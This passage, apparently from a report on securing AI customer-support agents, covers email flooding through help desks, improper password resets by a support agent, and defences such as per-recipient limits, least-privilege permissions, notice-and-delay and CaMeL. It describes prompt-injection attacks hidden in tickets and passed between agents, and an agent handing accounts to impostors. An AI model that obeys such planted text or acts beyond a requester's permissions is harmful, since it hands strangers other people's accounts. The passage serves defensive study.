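A first reply made only of fixed text can't contain a false police demand. The inconvenience to honest customers is small. Someone with several open requests may not know which one the email is about, but including a ticket number and the time of the request mostly solves this, and the company's own software generates both. Fixed text doesn't reduce the number of emails, and Zendesk warns that it doesn't stop unwanted tickets either.

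Zendesk's advice covers only the first reply. It accepts using the requester's name and title in later messages, because by then the operator has "established that the interaction is genuine". That is true only if someone has confirmed the address. In October 2025, support staff wrote to the website owner to ask what he wanted, in response to requests he had never made. It would be safer to keep the requester's words out of every message until the owner of the address confirms the request.

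An AI support agent writes new text each time, so its answer can't go in a first email limited to fixed text. The company can instead show the answer on the web page where the person typed the question and email only a template. Only the requester then sees the answer, and a genuine customer gets help at once. This works for general advice, but the page mustn't show anything from a customer's account until the requester has proved they have a right to see it.

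### Limits per recipient

Suppose 400 companies each allow five messages an hour to any one address. Every company keeps to its limit, and together they can send:

400 companies × 5 messages = 2,000 messages an hour

If the companies share one limit of five messages, the person gets five. Stricter separate limits help much less, because the person could still get 400 messages if each company were limited to one an hour.

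Five an hour also adds up to 120 a day, so a shared limit needs a daily ceiling too, perhaps ten.

Companies on the same platform can share a limit easily because the platform already handles all their messages and can count them without telling any company about another's customers. Sharing between platforms is harder and helps less. If the 400 companies are spread over four platforms and each platform enforces its own limit of five messages an hour, the person gets at most 20 an hour, 99% fewer than 2,000. A list shared by all four platforms would cut the 20 to five. Companies that run their own software leave a bigger gap. If 50 of the 400 do, they can still send 250 messages an hour in total.

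A list shared between platforms would also raise privacy problems, because it could reveal that someone had recently written to, say, a debt adviser or a clinic. It should therefore hold only a count for each address, without company names or message text, and the platforms should delete each count after a day. They could also replace each address with a code calculated from it using a secret key. If the calculation used no key, anyone with a list of email addresses could calculate the same codes and compare them. Under the GDPR, the coded addresses would usually still be personal data for whoever held the key. A platform that received only the answer "limit reached" would still learn that other companies had been writing to that person.

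Few honest customers contact more than five companies in an hour, so an honest customer who gets blocked will often be the victim of an attack. The attacker's false requests use up the victim's allowance, so no email comes when the victim needs help. Rossow described the same side effect for game players whose allowance an attacker had used up.

The limit should therefore hold back emails without discarding requests. It should count only messages prompted by unconfirmed requests, so that security alerts and conversations the customer has confirmed continue. The web page can show everyone the advice to sign in or write from their own address if no email arrives within ten minutes. If only people over the limit saw this advice, a stranger could learn from it that somebody's inbox was being flooded.

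### Acting only with the requester's permissions

None of these controls on messages would have stopped any of the improper password resets. Preventing them requires limiting what the agent may do for a particular requester.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, calls the general problem excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three causes: an agent has functions it doesn't need, permissions it doesn't need, or freedom to take serious steps without approval. The risk ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, which includes identity and privilege abuse.

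OWASP's main remedy is to carry out each action "in the context of that specific user", with only the privileges it needs. But developers often give an agent one powerful account and use it for every user. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports that two workplace assistants used the broad rights of their own service accounts instead of the rights of the employee making the request.

Someone who hasn't signed in to a support desk can only read the public help pages and leave a message, and the agent should be able to do no more than that on their behalf. Once a customer signs in, the agent can also look up that customer's orders. The system has to check these permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a scenario in which a support agent relies on permissions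 that the company checked only when the system started. An attacker who has taken over one component can then use account functions that should have required verification each time.

The check has to cover the details of an action as well as its type. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a test of limits on the authority that agents pass to each other, simulated a model that an attacker fully controlled. In 14 cases, the attacker's action had the same type as the user's real task, such as updating a scheduled payment, so a rule based on types couldn't distinguish them.

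Narrow tools make these checks simpler. An agent with a general email tool can write anything to anyone. OWASP recommends more specific functions. For example, a shop could give its agent a function that only emails a customer a copy of the current chat. The agent couldn't enter an address, because the program would fill in one the customer had already confirmed.

These permissions give anyone who steals the password all the owner's rights. An owner who is locked out can't use them and needs a separate recovery process.

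There is still little official guidance for customer service agents. In a concept paper, NIST asked how to define an agent's minimum privileges when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). But the first stage of the project covers agents that companies use internally, and NIST may take up public-facing agents later. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), has a summary of the comments and an invitation to submit more, but no finished guide.

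NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, describes consumer services as the harder case, partly because a company may struggle to tell an agent from a human when customers give the agent their passwords.

### Notice and a delay before account changes

A recovery process will sometimes accept the wrong person. Notice and delay give the real owner a chance to object. The company notifies every contact already on the account of the requested change, then waits a few days before making it.

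By Meta's figures, attackers took an average of about 450 accounts a day over 45 days. With a three-day delay, roughly 1,350 changes would still have been pending when Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, and Meta could have cancelled them all. The number would probably have been higher, because the thefts seem to have increased towards the end. More importantly, the first owners would have received a warning on 17 April, three days before losing anything. If a few had complained and somebody at Meta had read the complaints, the company might have found the fault before the first theft went through.

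This safeguard works only if the owner sees the notice. Silence from a dormant account, such as the Obama White House's, is not evidence of consent, so staff should review changes to such accounts. Owners can also miss an email in a flooded inbox, so the company should also show the warning in its app and send it by text.

The notice should let the person cancel the change but have no button to approve it. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Approving a change by mistake may lose someone the account, while cancelling one loses only time. The company should also accept only one pending change at a time, or people could be flooded with notices.

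These safeguards make honest owners wait. Three days without the account could be expensive for a small business that takes orders through Instagram. The company could shorten the wait for someone who uses a familiar device or a phone number already on the account, and keep the full delay for people who offer only a new email address.

### A way for outsiders to stop messages and report abuse

People who get messages they never asked for need a way to stop them without opening an account. Every automatic message could carry a link labelled "I didn't request this". It would open a page with a single button that closes the request, ends all messages about it and alerts the company's abuse team. Without the button, some security programs could close genuine requests, because they open every link in an email to check it. On a call, saying "wrong number" should have the same effect as pressing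 the button.

However, if 400 companies each have their own button for stopping automatic messages, the outsider has to press all 400. On a shared platform, one press could stop these messages from every company on it. The block should cover only messages prompted by unconfirmed requests, and it should end when the owner signs in or writes from that address. Otherwise, someone who pressed the button during the flood of messages in January might get no answer when they needed help in March.

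This safeguard does not prevent the first message, and some people will reasonably refuse to click a link in an email they didn't expect. The company should also accept a plain reply, as Moore recommended for auto-responders.

Stolen accounts are harder to report, because the victim can't sign in and the company again can't identify the person reporting. A message from an email address or phone number previously listed on the account could be enough to freeze further changes while staff decide who the owner is. The company can lift a mistaken freeze, but it can't undo what a thief does after being given the account. Freezes also need limits, so that nobody can use false reports to keep an owner locked out. These safeguards require human staff, whom the Instagram victims said they couldn't reach.

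Reports would also help to trace abusers, because they tell each company which log entries to keep.

### Why the checks belong outside the model

A company could write most of these rules into the model's instructions: email only confirmed addresses, send at most five messages an hour, never change an account without proof. But the model can't count messages across conversations, and a requester can keep asking until it breaks one of the other rules.

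Ordinary code is also easier to test than a model. A developer can test a program that compares two addresses by running it on thousands of examples, and expect the same results next month. A model may behave differently when its supplier releases a new version.

Current guidance agrees on this point. OWASP tells developers to enforce authorization in the systems that carry out an action, not to rely on the model to decide. NIST's post says that "model-only" guardrails can't yet fully handle the security problems of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for constraints that agents can't override, and say agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. They want agents to stop and hand uncertain cases to a person. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out resetting passwords for people who can't log in.

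Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and other companies told NIST that AI agents need their own verifiable identities, narrow authorization and very fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Fast revocation would have been useful to Meta only after it found the fault.

Instructions are still useful alongside the code. If the code blocks an email, the model should be given the reason and instructed to tell the customer what to do next. Otherwise, it might keep trying to send the email or say that it is on its way.

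### CaMeL and the cost of separating text from actions

Support agents also read text from strangers, such as tickets and attachments, which may contain hidden instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to make such text harmless by design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to summarise the day's complaints and send the summary to Dana. CaMeL would use two models for this. The first sees only the manager's request and writes a short program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana. The second reads the complaints and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks which data came from the complaints, and can check each action against the company's rules. A hostile complaint might distort the summary, but it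 can't add another recipient, because the program has no step for that.

CaMeL assumes that the person giving instructions is trustworthy, which is true of the manager but may not be true of a stranger in a support chat. If the shop treats the stranger's chat as a trusted request, CaMeL will carry out whatever the stranger asks. To prevent this, the shop would have to treat the chat as untrusted text too, or add a rule that messages go only to confirmed addresses. CaMeL's software can enforce that kind of rule. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, the software works outside the model, so a company can use it without access to the model's internals.

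Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affected the completion of 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With a 13.4-point drop, an agent that used to complete 800 of 1,000 requests would complete 666, and staff would have to handle another 134.

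Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attacks on each model in a second test. CaMeL cut their average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. A company with a strong model would accept a clear drawback for a benefit this test barely shows. The benefit may still be real, because they cite other research in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested.

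The attacks that still succeeded exploited the links between agents. Each agent had its own CaMeL protection, but when one passed a stranger's text to another, the second treated it as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded, though performance in the first test fell by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models. A company whose support agent hands cases to a separate billing agent would need this separation.

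Other researchers found larger drops in task completion on AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks on agents. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own design. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, which was less than half the rate without protection. Both papers proposed rival designs and used their own adaptations or reproductions of CaMeL, so their figures may understate CaMeL's performance. Limits on delegated authority also reduced performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Bounded Agents* measured a loss of 13.9 points under strict limits and 8.6 under an interactive version.

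By comparison, the street check that Zhao and colleagues tested in a shop's search tool did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed. But it addressed only one known danger, while CaMeL guards against hostile text in general. A company whose support agent has a few tools would probably do best to start with narrow checks on each tool. It could then add something like CaMeL where the agent has to read strangers' text and can also take actions with serious consequences.

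### Who pays for protecting outsiders

The operator pays for these safeguards, but much of the benefit goes to strangers, as with BCP 38's filters against forged packets. Defaults, platform rules, blocklists and legal liability can each make operators more likely to adopt them.

Default safeguards take little effort to implement and reach every operator that never opens the settings page, but they fail when even a minority of operators opt out. If 4,000 help desks share a platform and 10% turn verification off, those 400 could send one person 2,000 messages an hour by sending five each.

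A platform rule closes that gap because nobody can opt out. Zendesk already has such rules for sender authentication and for the text of requests. But a platform that imposes a burdensome rule may lose customers to a less careful rival, and some of Zendesk's customers threatened to leave over verification. Rules therefore suit safeguards that honest customers barely notice, such as fixed text and a shared limit per recipient. Verification works better as a default that customers can turn off. The platform could still restrict help desks that opt out, for example by limiting them to a combined total of one automatic message per address per day.

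Blocklists can get results where appeals to conscience fail. After Spamhaus listed several mail services in 2016, they cleaned up quickly. But a listing comes only after the harm, and it also affects innocent companies that send mail through the same servers. It has no effect on a company that lets strangers into accounts but sends no spam.

Liability puts the cost on the company that could have prevented the harm. In the US, it already gives companies a strong reason to check a phone number before an AI voice calls it, but people flooded with plain confirmation emails have no similar claim. Payments per message would work poorly against distributed floods, in which each company sends one or two emails, and they might attract people who invite messages in order to sue. Liability fits account theft better, since the damage is serious and only the operator controls the check.

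Of the four safeguards, a platform rule that limits messages per recipient probably offers the most protection for the least trouble. It doesn't require thousands of operators to act, and few customers would notice it.

### What an operator can measure

One useful figure is the share of automatic messages that go to addresses with no earlier contact, meaning no order, sign-in or confirmed request. Suppose a shop normally sends 2,000 confirmations a day, 300 of them to unknown addresses. One day it sends 2,900, with 1,200 going to unknown addresses. A sale might explain the 45% rise in the total, but messages to unknown addresses have quadrupled.

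This would reveal when one help desk is being used against many people, but it would miss an attack that uses hundreds of help desks against one person. To detect that, the platform would have to count how many different companies write to the same address within an hour. It should look at the highest counts, because an average would hide the few people who are badly affected, like the nine whom one mail service flooded in 2016.

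To monitor account changes, an operator can count the password reset links its agent sends to addresses that weren't on the account when the conversation began. Even one should set off an alarm. At Meta, such an alarm could have gone off on the first day. If the operator allows a new address after other proof, it can track how many owners cancel the change during the waiting period and how many report a theft in the following month.

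The operator should also measure how often the safeguards block honest customers. Staff could read a random sample of unconfirmed requests. If 4,000 requests go unconfirmed in a month and 30 out of a sample of 200 look genuine, then about 600 customers didn't get through, with a margin of error of roughly 200 either way. The operator could use that estimate to decide whether verification needs a clearer email or an easier alternative.

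A more direct measure, taken from outsiders' reports, is the time between a person's first complaint and the last unwanted message they receive. For the website owner who complained to Zendesk in October 2025, that time was at least three days.
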